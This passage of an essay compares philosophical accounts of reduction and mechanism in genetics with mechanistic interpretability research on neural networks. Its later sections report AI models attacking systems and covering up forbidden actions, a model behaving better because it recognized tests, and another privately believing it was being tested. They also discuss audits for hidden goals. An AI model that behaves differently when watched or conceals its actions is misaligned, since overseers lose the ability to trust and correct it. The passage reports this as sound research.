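Darden and Maull treat the theory of the *lac* operon in the same way. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod inferred from genetic experiments that one gene makes a "repressor", which blocks the operator when there is no lactose. Their experiments could not determine whether the repressor was RNA or protein. Biochemists isolated it in 1966 by testing for its ability to bind to sugars related to lactose, which the theory had predicted. It was a protein, and it was missing or defective in mutants that make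 the operon's enzymes all the time. The link here is causal, and Darden and Maull suspect that causal links look more like reductions than part-whole links do.

### Entities, activities and missing steps

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, offer an account of explanation that suits such cases. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When a cell copies DNA, the entities include the two chains and the free nucleotides, and the activities include unwinding and bonding. The organization includes the order of these steps and the way the bases line up. Explaining the copying means describing how all this produces two molecules from one, which doesn't require stating a law.

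A mechanism schema, such as "DNA → RNA → protein", is an abstract description that biologists can fill in for a particular case. Each arrow in the schema stands for known activities. In a mechanism sketch, some entities or activities are still unknown. If a biologist writes A → B → C but can't say what B does to produce C, the second arrow marks a gap for research to fill.

Machamer and colleagues illustrate this with two diagrams of how cells make proteins. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew the energy source and the place in the cell where amino acids join together, but nothing in his diagram would put the amino acids in the right order. In 1954 James Watson, adapting an idea from the physicist George Gamow, proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes and that each kind of amino acid falls into the hole that fits it. His proposal supplied the missing activity, but it was wrong.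 Most of a cell's RNA is in the ribosomes, where proteins form, and biologists found that this RNA is very similar in species whose DNA is very different. It could hardly have the variety of holes needed to order the amino acids in so many different proteins.

Biologists filled the gap with two more kinds of RNA. Messenger RNA carries a copy of the DNA sequence to the ribosome, and transfer RNAs bring the amino acids. The bases of the transfer RNAs pair with those of the messenger through weak hydrogen bonds, which puts the amino acids in order. The finished account needed both Zamecnik's chemistry and Watson's interest in sequence.

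Machamer and colleagues accept that even a false description of a mechanism can make a phenomenon intelligible, as the holes did. A convincing account of how something could work is therefore only a candidate explanation, and the comparison between species eliminated the one based on holes.

Their account also makes the choice that Kitcher posed between chromosomes and molecules less stark. They define levels in terms of parts and wholes, where the parts belong to the mechanism that produces the higher-level phenomenon. Researchers in a field stop explaining at whatever level they find unproblematic, and molecular biologists seldom go down to quantum theory. But a full explanation usually refers to several levels, because a part's activity makes sense only within the mechanism it belongs to.

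### Matching the order of map, DNA and protein

A genetic map places mutations along a line, and DNA and newly made proteins are chains, so biologists could ask whether the order is the same in all three, a match they call collinearity. To test it, they needed to map mutations within a single gene, where exchanges between mutations are too rare to find by counting flies.

Seymour Benzer overcame this in 1955 with T4, a virus that infects *E. coli*. As *Evolution of temperate pathogens* explains, mutants in the virus's *rII* region grow on one strain of the bacterium but not on another that carries the DNA of a second virus. Benzer could infect the first strain with two different mutants and transfer their offspring to the second. With few exceptions, only offspring in which an exchange had restored a normal *rII* region would grow there.

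Suppose an exchange falls between two mutations in one of every 10,000 offspring. Bridges' testcross, with 2,839 flies, would probably have contained no such case. A sample of 100 million viruses would contain about 10,000. Half of these would carry both mutations and half neither, and the roughly 5,000 with neither would grow and leave visible spots. According to the obituary *Seymour Benzer 1921–2007 The Man Who Took Us from Genes to Behaviour*, Benzer eventually mapped about 20,000 mutants, producing a line of about 1,000 units, each the size of a single nucleotide.

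Benzer also infected the second strain with two mutants at once. If they had damaged different functions, each could supply what the other lacked, and both would grow. Feng and colleagues later applied the same logic to pod color. The *rII* region behaved as two units of function, which Benzer called cistrons, each with many places where mutation and recombination could occur. The classical gene had been the unit of mutation, recombination and function, and Benzer's work separated these roles. *Has Classical Gene Position Been Practically Reduced?* puts the modern unit of mutation at one nucleotide and the unit of recombination at between two and perhaps twelve nucleotides.

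Francis Crick and colleagues used the same viruses in 1961 to show that cells read the genetic code in groups of three. Adding one or two nucleotides near the start of a gene shifts every later group and usually ruins the product, but adding three can restore its function because the groups after the third addition are read correctly again. They established this by crossing viruses, before anyone could read a DNA sequence.

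Benzer had no protein to compare with the *rII* map. In 1964 Charles Yanofsky and colleagues compared a genetic map with a protein, using a gene that *E. coli* needs to make the amino acid tryptophan. They mapped mutations in the gene by crossing bacteria, then identified the amino acid that had changed in each mutant's protein. The mutations appeared in the same order on the map as the amino acid changes did in the protein. In two mutants the same glycine had changed, to arginine in one and to glutamic acid in the other. Crosses between these two occasionally restored the glycine, so recombination must have occurred within the three nucleotides that code for it.

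For two such mutations x and y, let m be the position on the map and a the position of the changed amino acid. If both are counted from the same end of the gene, collinearity means that

if m(x) < m(y), then a(x) ≤ a(y).

The positions in the protein can be equal because two mutations can affect the same amino acid. The rule is useful in the laboratory because, if a new mutation lies between two known ones on the map, a biochemist needs to search only the stretch of protein between the two known changes.

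The rule is still far from a bridge law for "gene". It preserves order but doesn't specify which nucleotides correspond to a given place on the map. It also applies only to mutations that change an amino acid, so it doesn't cover the missing DNA that makes pea pods yellow. In many organisms, some stretches of a gene match nothing in the protein because of splicing. Biologists can explain both the rule and its limits by the mechanism, in which the cell reads a template from one end to the other.

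### Kitcher's complaint and the replies

In a footnote to the 1984 paper, Kitcher credits Darden, Maull and Wimsatt with genuine insights. But he objects that they leave terms such as "field", "level" and "mechanism" unexplained, sometimes use them inconsistently, and so never say precisely how classical and molecular genetics are related.

This criticism is a little unfair to Darden and Maull, who do define a field. But they admit they have no criterion for distinguishing a field from a larger or smaller one, and they doubt that one criterion would suit every period of history. The boundary between genetics and cytology also matters to Kitcher's own claim that classical genetics has no laws to derive.

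Machamer and colleagues later defined mechanisms and levels, though their definition of a mechanism is broad enough to fit many things. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, acknowledge that accounts of mechanism differ in terminology and scope. They claim only that explaining something in the life sciences often means specifying a mechanism.

Darden also answered Kitcher's question more directly. As Baetu summarizes the answer in *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories*, classical and molecular genetics describe separate mechanisms that operate one after another. Classical geneticists explained how alleles separate and recombine, but not how they copy themselves or affect traits. Molecular biologists later explained both.

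Baetu thinks this answer is correct but incomplete, because molecular findings can also change the *classical* part of an explanation. In Baetu's hypothetical example, a trait requires three enzymes, each with its own gene. The first gene never varies in the population. The other two enzymes work only when joined, and an organism with one broken copy of each of their genes has the mutant trait. If a geneticist crosses a strain that lacks the second enzyme with a strain that lacks the third, all the offspring are mutants, and the geneticist wrongly concludes that the strains have defects in the same gene.

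More breeding could sometimes correct this mistake. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, 5/16 of the next generation should be normal, compared with none if a single gene is defective. If the genes are very close together, normal offspring would be rare, and biochemistry would reveal the mistake much faster. In either case, the finding changes the number of genes in the explanation, but the geneticist still uses the classical rules to work out the offspring.

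### What philosophers ask of a mechanism in a network

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behavior into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform them, and intervening to test the result. The parts need not be neurons or layers, since training may have produced functional units that cut across both.

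Their main example is the circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that Cammarata and others studied. The researchers grouped neurons by what they responded to, then followed the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. They concluded that simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and early curves, and that these combine into curve detectors. To test whether the neurons instead recognized particular curved objects, the researchers used artificial images and found that the responses did not depend on the curve's color or on whether the shape was filled in. They also set the weights of a new circuit by hand according to their description, and its responses closely matched those of the original.

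Kästner and Crook regard this rebuilding as a severe test, one the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. The rebuilding shows that the described mechanism is enough to detect curves. But a circuit that worked differently might respond similarly, just as many different circuits computed XOR in the networks of Méloux and colleagues. The evidence that InceptionV1 itself works this way comes mostly from its connections.

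Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn against treating the study of a model's behavior as a rival to the study of its internals. Behavioral tests identify what needs explaining, and tests designed to find unusual errors and points of breakdown can also narrow down which algorithm the model might be using. This is analogous to how cytologists learned from breeding results what to look for in chromosomes.

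Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Sparse autoencoders trained with different settings produce finer or coarser lists of features, and many researchers conclude that they have not yet found the right list. Williams and colleagues reply that scientists describe mechanisms at several levels, and should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good answer when the descriptions nest, as DNA copying nests inside cell division, but a weaker one when two descriptions at the same level disagree about which computation took place.

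Some of Kitcher's concern about vague terms also applies to interpretability. Researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for what it represents, such as a curve. Confusing the two makes it easy to assume that a network uses any information an experimenter can read from it. For example, some researchers trained classifiers that could tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that a belief must also drive the model's behavior, and that the classifiers did not generalize well. Later experimenters therefore used new datasets and tested whether changing the activations changed the output.

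Hu and colleagues include this distinction in a longer series of questions. Researchers should first treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They should then ask whether the network uses the information they found, what operation each part performs, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other conditions or models. Depending on the answer to the last question, they may go back and choose a different unit. At every step, they should check how much the result depends on how they measured it.

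A list of parts and their roles is not enough to show how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues use the example of experiments on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, matching areas in the two halves of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one area, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either area could therefore maintain the plan and help restore it in the other. Silencing only one area would not have shown where the recovery came from, just as ablating only one of GPT-2's attention heads does not show which other heads compensate for it.

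## Schaffner's turn to partial explanations

Schaffner, like other philosophers at the time, moved from theory reduction toward accounts of mechanisms. Between the 1960s and 2006, he made increasingly modest claims for the reduction of one theory to another, though he kept parts of his original model.

### A kind of reduction that biologists could do without

Schaffner made the first concession in 1974, in *The Peripherality of Reductionism in the Development of Molecular Biology*. He still thought a formal reduction was possible in principle, but he granted that pursuing one had been peripheral to molecular biology's advances. The work on the *lac* operon makes this plausible. Jacob and Monod inferred the repressor from genetic experiments before anyone knew what it was made of. If they had first tried to define every genetic term chemically, they would probably have made no progress.

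Hull thought this concession undermined Schaffner's account of reduction. Molecular biology is the standard example of a successful reductionist science, so a notion of reduction that is peripheral to its success is probably the wrong one.

Schaffner answered that a model of reduction can clarify how two theories are related without describing how scientists work. Faucher (2006), in *What's behind a smile?*, reports that in his 1993 book Schaffner still regarded a modified version of Nagel's model as the right framework for "deeper logical questions". One such question is how biologists can establish that two terms with different meanings, such as "gene" and "stretch of DNA", refer to the same thing.

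Mathematicians might defend formal logic in a similar way, since they seldom write proofs in it but use it to explain what makes a proof valid. However, a mathematician can usually write out the formal proof if someone doubts it. When Schaffner made his defense, nobody had yet written out the derivation of Mendel's second law from chemistry.

### Mixtures of reduction and replacement

Schaffner called the framework in his 1993 book, *Discovery and Explanation in Biology and Medicine*, the general reduction-replacement model. Bickle's *Structuralist Contributions* traces it to the general paradigm Schaffner proposed in 1967. Endicott's *Reinforcing the Three ‘R’s* treats it as a model of how sciences become unified, and as the ancestor of a later "New Wave" approach to reduction.

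At one end of the model's range, scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory from the new one. At the other end, the new theory replaces the old one and explains the same experimental results in its own terms, as the oxygen theory did with the phlogiston theory. In between, scientists can connect some of the old terms to the new theory and drop others.

Genetics looks like such a mixture. Molecular biologists have matched many classical alleles to particular DNA sequences, but Benzer's experiments showed that no single unit serves for mutation, recombination and function. A philosopher who calls genetics simply "reduced" or "replaced" has to ignore one of these results. But a model that allows every outcome no longer predicts that genetics will reduce to molecular biology.

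In the same book, Schaffner compared this model with a causal-mechanical one, in which scientists explain something by describing its causes and need not derive a theory. According to Faucher, Schaffner thought the causal-mechanical model could "not be the whole story". By 2006 he was giving it much more weight.

### The Cheshire cat's smile

In *Reduction: the Cheshire cat problem and a return to roots*, Schaffner (2006) describes sweeping reductions of one branch of science to another as largely a myth. A few exist in the physical sciences, where they depend on special conditions. In biology they fade on inspection and leave only "fragmentary patchy explanations", as the Cheshire cat leaves only its smile. These explain part of a phenomenon in terms from several levels. Schaffner considered them very important, and elsewhere called this piecemeal kind of reduction "creeping".

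Schaffner now advised philosophers to start from scientific explanation in general, though he kept three conditions from the older models of reduction. He held that the explanation in a typical research article combines the entities and causal relations that a field already works with and a "preferred causal model system", which is the causal model that the researchers favor for the organism they are studying.

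His example is the feeding behavior of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which eats bacteria. Some wild strains feed alone, while others gather in groups. Biologists explained the difference in several steps:

1. They traced it to a single amino acid in a receptor protein called NPR-1. Solitary worms become strongly social if a mutation disables the protein.
2. In 2002 Mario de Bono, Cornelia Bargmann and colleagues killed two kinds of sensory neuron that detect harmful conditions. Social worms then fed alone, so these neurons promote grouping.
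3. They found that grouping also requires certain genes active in these neurons. Two of the genes code for channel proteins that help turn a stimulus into a nerve signal, and two others help put receptors in the right place.
4. When they also disabled a gene called *osm-3*, some of the worms that had stopped grouping started again. Since 26 sensory neurons need *osm-3* to develop properly, some of those neurons probably discourage grouping.

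The Scientist's *worms stress and feeding behavior* summarizes the resulting model, in which sensory inputs have opposing effects. Unpleasant stimuli push the worms together, and signals from neurons that use *osm-3* keep them apart.

The first step is a good example of Waters' difference principle, and the third describes molecules. But the explanation also has to include whole neurons and how worms behave toward one another, and a stimulus is described as "harmful" without any account of its chemistry. Schaffner therefore finds the explanation partly reductive and partly nonreductive.

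The 2002 model had large gaps. It did not specify the stimulus, which of the 26 neurons discourage grouping, or how the signal travels from the sensory neurons to the muscles. Geneticists had also collected forty mutations that made social worms less social, most of which were not yet in the model. In 2004, researchers narrowed one gap by finding that social worms are avoiding high levels of oxygen and spread out when the level falls. This filled in a missing step without overturning the steps biologists already had, as one would hope with a mechanism sketch.

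Hull's complaint does not apply to this kind of reduction, because molecular biologists do publish partial explanations. But Schaffner avoided the complaint by changing his claim. In 1969 he had said that one science was being reduced to another. The worm example shows only that molecules can provide part of an explanation, which most antireductionists, including Kitcher, had already accepted.

### What attribution graphs leave out

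Interpretability researchers have produced similar partial explanations and measured some of what is missing from them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. These graphs show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

To draw one, they first trained a substitute for the model's neurons, similar to a sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features. On any prompt, the substitute reproduces the activations in a layer imperfectly. If **m** is the layer's true output, aᵢ the strength of feature i and **d**ᵢ its direction, then

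**m** = a₁**d**₁ + a₂**d**₂ + … + **e**,

where **e** is the error, meaning whatever the features failed to reproduce. The graph includes the error as a separate node. With the errors added, the substitute matches Haiku's output exactly, but this match is no evidence for the features, because **e** would make the equation balance however bad they were.

By one standard measure, the error in Haiku averaged about 22 percent. Nobody knows in detail what the error contains. Part of it is probably concepts for which the substitute had no feature, since even 30 million features may not cover everything the model can represent. An error node influences other nodes, but the graph shows nothing that influences it, so researchers can't trace an effect back past an error node. In one test, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was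 an error node, so the graph could not show how the model had recognized the request.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers judged this success rate themselves, and it does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model. They published a selection of the successes, and they stress that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

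### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main project of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, but that over the past year the team has moved toward work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying models at different levels of abstraction, a step toward the mixture of levels in Schaffner's worm example.

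Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while building tools that translate internal activity into text seems tractable.

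Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

These decisions are weak evidence about whether a complete explanation is possible. A team that expects trouble within 18 months has good reason to set aside a project that might take ten years, even if it would eventually succeed. Schaffner was under no such time pressure, and he concluded that sweeping reductions are rare based on the explanations biologists had given.

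### Coverage, prediction and use

If most explanations will be partial, researchers need a way to tell a good one from a bad one. An obvious measure is coverage, the share of the phenomenon that the explanation accounts for. In the worm there is no agreed total to take a share of, but in a network researchers can calculate one. The completeness score of an attribution graph is roughly the share of the influence on its important nodes that comes from nodes other than errors. Anthropic's researchers cut one graph down to different sizes, and counted everything they removed as error:

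| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 27 nodes much more easily than 236, but the smaller graph leaves out much more of the influence. The choice of score also matters, because the replacement score is stricter than the completeness score and counts only paths from input to output that avoid every error. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that simplified graphs for two questions about capitals averaged 0.83 for completeness but only 0.53 for replacement. This gap is unsurprising, because one failed step makes the whole path fail. If each step had an independent 83 percent chance of avoiding an error, a three-step path would avoid errors only 57 percent of the time.

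Scores based on a model's output can also be misleading. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected to how researchers reported results for sparse autoencoders. Replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's version raised the model's loss by a seemingly small amount, but Bushnaq estimated that the damaged model was typically no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. Later methods may do better, but the objection applies to any score on which the last few gains are the hardest. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a network, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the model's most probable outputs. A researcher who checked only those outputs would therefore overestimate how much of the computation that part performs.

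A graph with high coverage can also omit the step that most needs explaining, because the graphs take as given which earlier tokens each attention head draws on. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this, but not why the attention heads drew on that word.

Prediction is a better test of whether the explanation identifies a cause. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If the model uses the Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

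This is strong evidence for the Texas step, and getting it did not require a complete account of the model. The graphs' more detailed predictions are less reliable. They predict reasonably well how a change will affect the next layer or so, but do much worse many layers later. The scope of a finding can also be hard to predict. In only about half of the poems they examined, the researchers found that Haiku activated features for a rhyming word before it began the line that would end with that word. Either the model does not always plan ahead, or the substitute lacked the right features.

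Both companies now emphasize the third standard, usefulness. Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to zero, but partly because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They did not need to know how the model recognized a test, only that this direction mattered. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8 percent may still have been an underestimate.

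A tool can be useful even when its explanations are not fully trustworthy. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly require the descriptions to be true. The descriptions still helped auditors discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the auditors confirmed this by other methods. Lindsey says such tools now support monitors at Anthropic but are not reliable enough to be the main defense.

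Other methods can confirm what a tool finds, but they are no help when it finds nothing, so coverage matters for interpreting a clean result. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect such a goal 95 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent. If it would detect the goal only 25 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 7.7 percent. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues warned that if their own method failed to find problems, this would be only very modest evidence of safety, because there was a significant chance that they had missed them.

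## How reductionist research methods bias their own results

The philosopher William Wimsatt argues that partial explanations leave things out in a pattern. Researchers who explain a system by its parts tend to neglect its surroundings, so their errors mostly run in one direction and may not even out as explanations accumulate. Wimsatt analyzed reductionist explanation in 1976, published a list of its biases in 1980, and combined the two in *Reductionism and its heuristics* (2006).

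The argument starts with a researcher drawing a boundary around the system to be studied. Everything outside the boundary is the environment. Both are too complicated to study in full, so the researcher has to simplify somewhere. Treating the system as uniform would leave no parts to investigate, but treating the environment as uniform and constant seems harmless because the researcher isn't trying to explain it. Researchers therefore simplify the environment first, and more severely than the system.

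Wimsatt classes reductionist research methods as heuristics, which are shortcuts that take little effort and often work but carry no guarantee. Their errors are systematic, like those of a shopper who rounds every price down to the dollar and so always expects too small a bill. If the shopper rounded to the nearest dollar instead, the errors would mostly cancel.

### Models of group selection

Wimsatt's main case is group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it do better than groups that lack it, even if it harms the individuals who carry it. Leading theorists had built models in which group selection was too weak to matter much. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade criticized the assumptions behind these models. One was a "migrant pool", to which every group contributes migrants and from which every new group draws its founders at random.

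Wimsatt (2002), in *Using False Models to Elaborate Constraints on Processes*, recalls noticing in 1975 that a migrant pool amounts to blending inheritance between groups. Before Mendel's work became known, many breeders believed that offspring were a blend of their parents. Under that theory, random mating halves the variance in a population every generation, soon leaving little variation for natural selection to act on. A migrant pool mixes all the groups at once, so variation between groups disappears even faster.

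To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that half the groups consist entirely of cooperators and the other half have none. The share of cooperators then has a variance of 0.25 between groups. Each new group has 20 founders.

| Where the founders come from | Variance between new groups |
|---|---|
| All from one old group | 0.25 |
| Ten from each of two old groups, paired at random | 0.125 |
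| All at random from the common pool | 0.0125 |

The pool removes 95 percent of the variance between groups in one generation. Nearly every group then has a similar mix of cooperators and freeloaders, so few groups have much advantage over others, while freeloaders still do better within each group. Wimsatt remarks that the models had shown group selection to be insignificant where there were no groups.

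Without meaning to exclude groups, the theorists had simplified the structure of the population, which is part of the environment for someone interested in genes and individuals. The direction of the error is also predictable, because new groups founded by near neighbors would keep more of the variance.

According to *Why the Gene Will Not Return* (Lloyd, 2005), Wade's criticism led to a burst of research on selection above the level of the individual, and Wade and colleagues produced experimental evidence that group selection can be effective. Those experiments don't show how often group selection matters in nature, but models that assumed away most of the differences between groups could not have shown that either.

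### Other biases on Wimsatt's list

The same preference for what lies inside the boundary affects how researchers describe what they study. Biologists often speak of fitness as if it were a property of the gene alone, though it also depends on the environment. Lloyd discusses the example of the sickle-cell allele. Where malaria is common, people with one copy do better than people with none, so the allele doesn't have the same fitness everywhere.

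Another bias comes from holding the context fixed while varying one part at a time. This is good practice, but a geneticist who raises every fly at the same temperature cannot discover that an allele acts differently in the cold, and may conclude that temperature is unimportant. Wimsatt suggests that Mendel's choice of clear-cut traits had a similar effect. He thinks it probably excluded many traits that depend on interactions between genes, which made Mendel's theory look more general than it was.

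Researchers may also test an idea only in the setting where they developed it. The flies in Morgan's laboratory, for instance, were close relatives, so an allele that had a uniform effect there might vary in its effect in the wild.

Finally, researchers may credit one part with something that depends on many parts working together. When an animal loses an ability after a brain injury, for example, they may conclude that the damaged region produced that ability. Wimsatt compares this to deciding that spark plugs are "sputter suppressors" because a car sputters without them. Morgan warned against a similar mistake in 1916, writing that calling a trait the product of a gene means "no more than that it is the most conspicuous effect of the factor".

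### Correcting for a known bias

Wimsatt does not advise researchers to give up these methods. Anyone who knows how a shortcut works can predict where it will fail and check there. One check is to redraw the system's boundary to include something previously treated as environment, and see whether the result still holds. Another is to model the same process one level up and one level down, and see whether the assumptions still make sense.

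Wimsatt trusts results that are robust, meaning that several independent methods lead to them. If two methods are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1 percent of cases. If they share the assumption that causes the error, the second method can't catch it. Several models of group selection could agree because they all assumed a migrant pool, and their agreement would then be no evidence that this assumption was realistic.

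Genetics shows how productive a biased method can be. Until the early twentieth century, biologists expected a theory of heredity to explain both how traits pass between generations and how they develop in each individual. Morgan's school explained inheritance but set development aside, and critics such as Bateson kept objecting to the omission. In 1922 Hermann Muller pointed out that mutations with very different effects on development were equally heritable, which gave geneticists a reason to study inheritance separately. This narrower problem was solvable, but Wimsatt warns that researchers can forget they have changed the problem and announce that they have solved the original one.

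A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Wimsatt's 2007 book describes a further benefit of starting as a reductionist, which is that researchers discover how much depends on the organization of the parts when they could not have seen this otherwise.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Wimsatt does not discuss neural networks, so any counterparts of these biases in interpretability research are analogies. A network's environment includes the text it processes and the training that produced it, and interpretability researchers often simplify both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field partly by the attempt to understand the network in isolation from the larger system around it.

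A researcher can mistake a property of the text for something the network has learned. Researchers often evaluate the features that a sparse autoencoder finds by having a language model describe each feature, then scoring how well the description predicts which words activate that feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell nearly to chance.

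The descriptions of the random networks may be true. A random network can pass on patterns in its input, so a feature might respond reliably to one word. But that would show nothing about what training had added. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks create some of this structure themselves, but they leave the question open. They did find a difference that the scores had missed. In the later layers of trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks most still responded to only one or a few.

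*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scanner measures many points, and at the usual threshold one test in 20 comes out positive on pure noise. Correcting for the number of tests removed the salmon's apparent reactions. Some false positives in interpretability are harder to remove, because a method can do much better than chance even on a random network.

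The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomized version of the network and measuring how much more the analysis finds in the trained one. This is an unusually good control. Biologists cannot make a fly with the usual cells wired together at random, but randomizing a network's weights is easy. Researchers can also find out where a result comes from by randomizing a single block of layers or using a partly trained network. When the paper applied such a test to probes, which are small classifiers that read information from activations, some findings disappeared and others shrank considerably. Passing the test is still only weak evidence for an explanation, since several incompatible explanations may all pass.

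*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar control to the autoencoders. It first tested them on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This bias toward common features is a systematic error of the kind Wimsatt describes, and it is worrying for anyone looking for rare behavior.

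They then trained autoencoders on real activations with some components fixed at random values or kept close to them. For the quality of their descriptions, these autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. For making targeted changes to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The comparison is somewhat less damaging than it sounds, because one version let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Even so, a high score does not establish that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

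### One template and one checkpoint

Circuit searches typically use many prompts built from one template, such as the sentences about Mary and John. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the resulting circuit can change when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same set. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reduced this instability with an improved search method. Across four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000, the new method's circuits had more connections in common than those from an existing method, and reproduced the model's behavior about equally well.

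Different templates still activated different circuits, so the paper recommends searching each template separately. This is a sensible way to get a stable result, but the result then describes only one template. Researchers can remove random sampling noise with a larger sample, but they have to vary the context to see whether a circuit depends on it. The differences between circuits may also be superficial, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that several circuits can implement the same mechanism.

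Researchers also tend to study a single checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one stage of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this makes it hard to tell whether a finding applies to networks in general or only to the one studied. They cite *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which followed nine versions of a small Pythia model, differing only in random seed, through 154 checkpoints. The attention heads most responsible for working out the meaning of ambiguous words were in different layers in different versions, so an explanation that named a particular layer could be true of only some of them.

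A finding may also stop being true as training continues. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. When "A" reappears after an earlier "A B", they help produce "B". They form early, around when models get better at learning from examples in the prompt. Biderman and colleagues report that models later rely less on these heads as they memorize the tasks in their weights. Someone who studied only an early checkpoint would overestimate the importance of induction heads in the finished model.

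### Evidence about a single attention head

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines the temptation to attribute the work of many parts to one. Many researchers would conclude that an attention head performs a particular step of a computation if removing the head damages the answer, a classifier can read the relevant information from the head's output, and restoring the original output repairs the damage.

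If a head performs a computation, its output should be able to carry the result into another prompt. In the cases the paper tested, the three kinds of evidence did not guarantee this. A head's output may be useful only in combination with everything else the model has computed for that prompt, as a spark plug is useful only in an engine. The test can detect transfer when it occurs, as it did with function vectors, which are patterns of activity already known to transfer a task from one prompt to another. The paper also included swaps between prompts with the same answer, to check that an apparent transfer was specific to the computation.

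### Including training in the system

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to include a model's training history in the system they study. They argue that most interpretability work describes what a finished model computes but doesn't explain why training produced that computation. Morgan's genetics had a similar gap, because it explained inheritance but left out development.

A good example is neurons that respond to only one class of image. Researchers found that these neurons made a network perform worse, although they had seemed ideal for explaining it. Later work explained them as leftovers from an early stage of training. A study of only the finished network could describe these neurons correctly without explaining why they were there.

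Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, correct training when something goes wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. In one of the early successes, a team noticed that language models acquire an internal representation of grammar quite suddenly. By changing when this happened, the team confirmed that the representation led to a later improvement in the models' use of grammar.

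A practical difficulty with the proposal is its cost. One team trained hundreds of small models to connect attention patterns with behavior, but nobody could afford to do that with the largest models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that findings from toy models may not apply to large networks. A science of training based on small models could therefore reintroduce the bias of testing an idea only in the setting where it was developed. Biderman and colleagues also accept that safety work cannot wait for a full theory and that short-term fixes are often necessary.

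### Whether to start from the top

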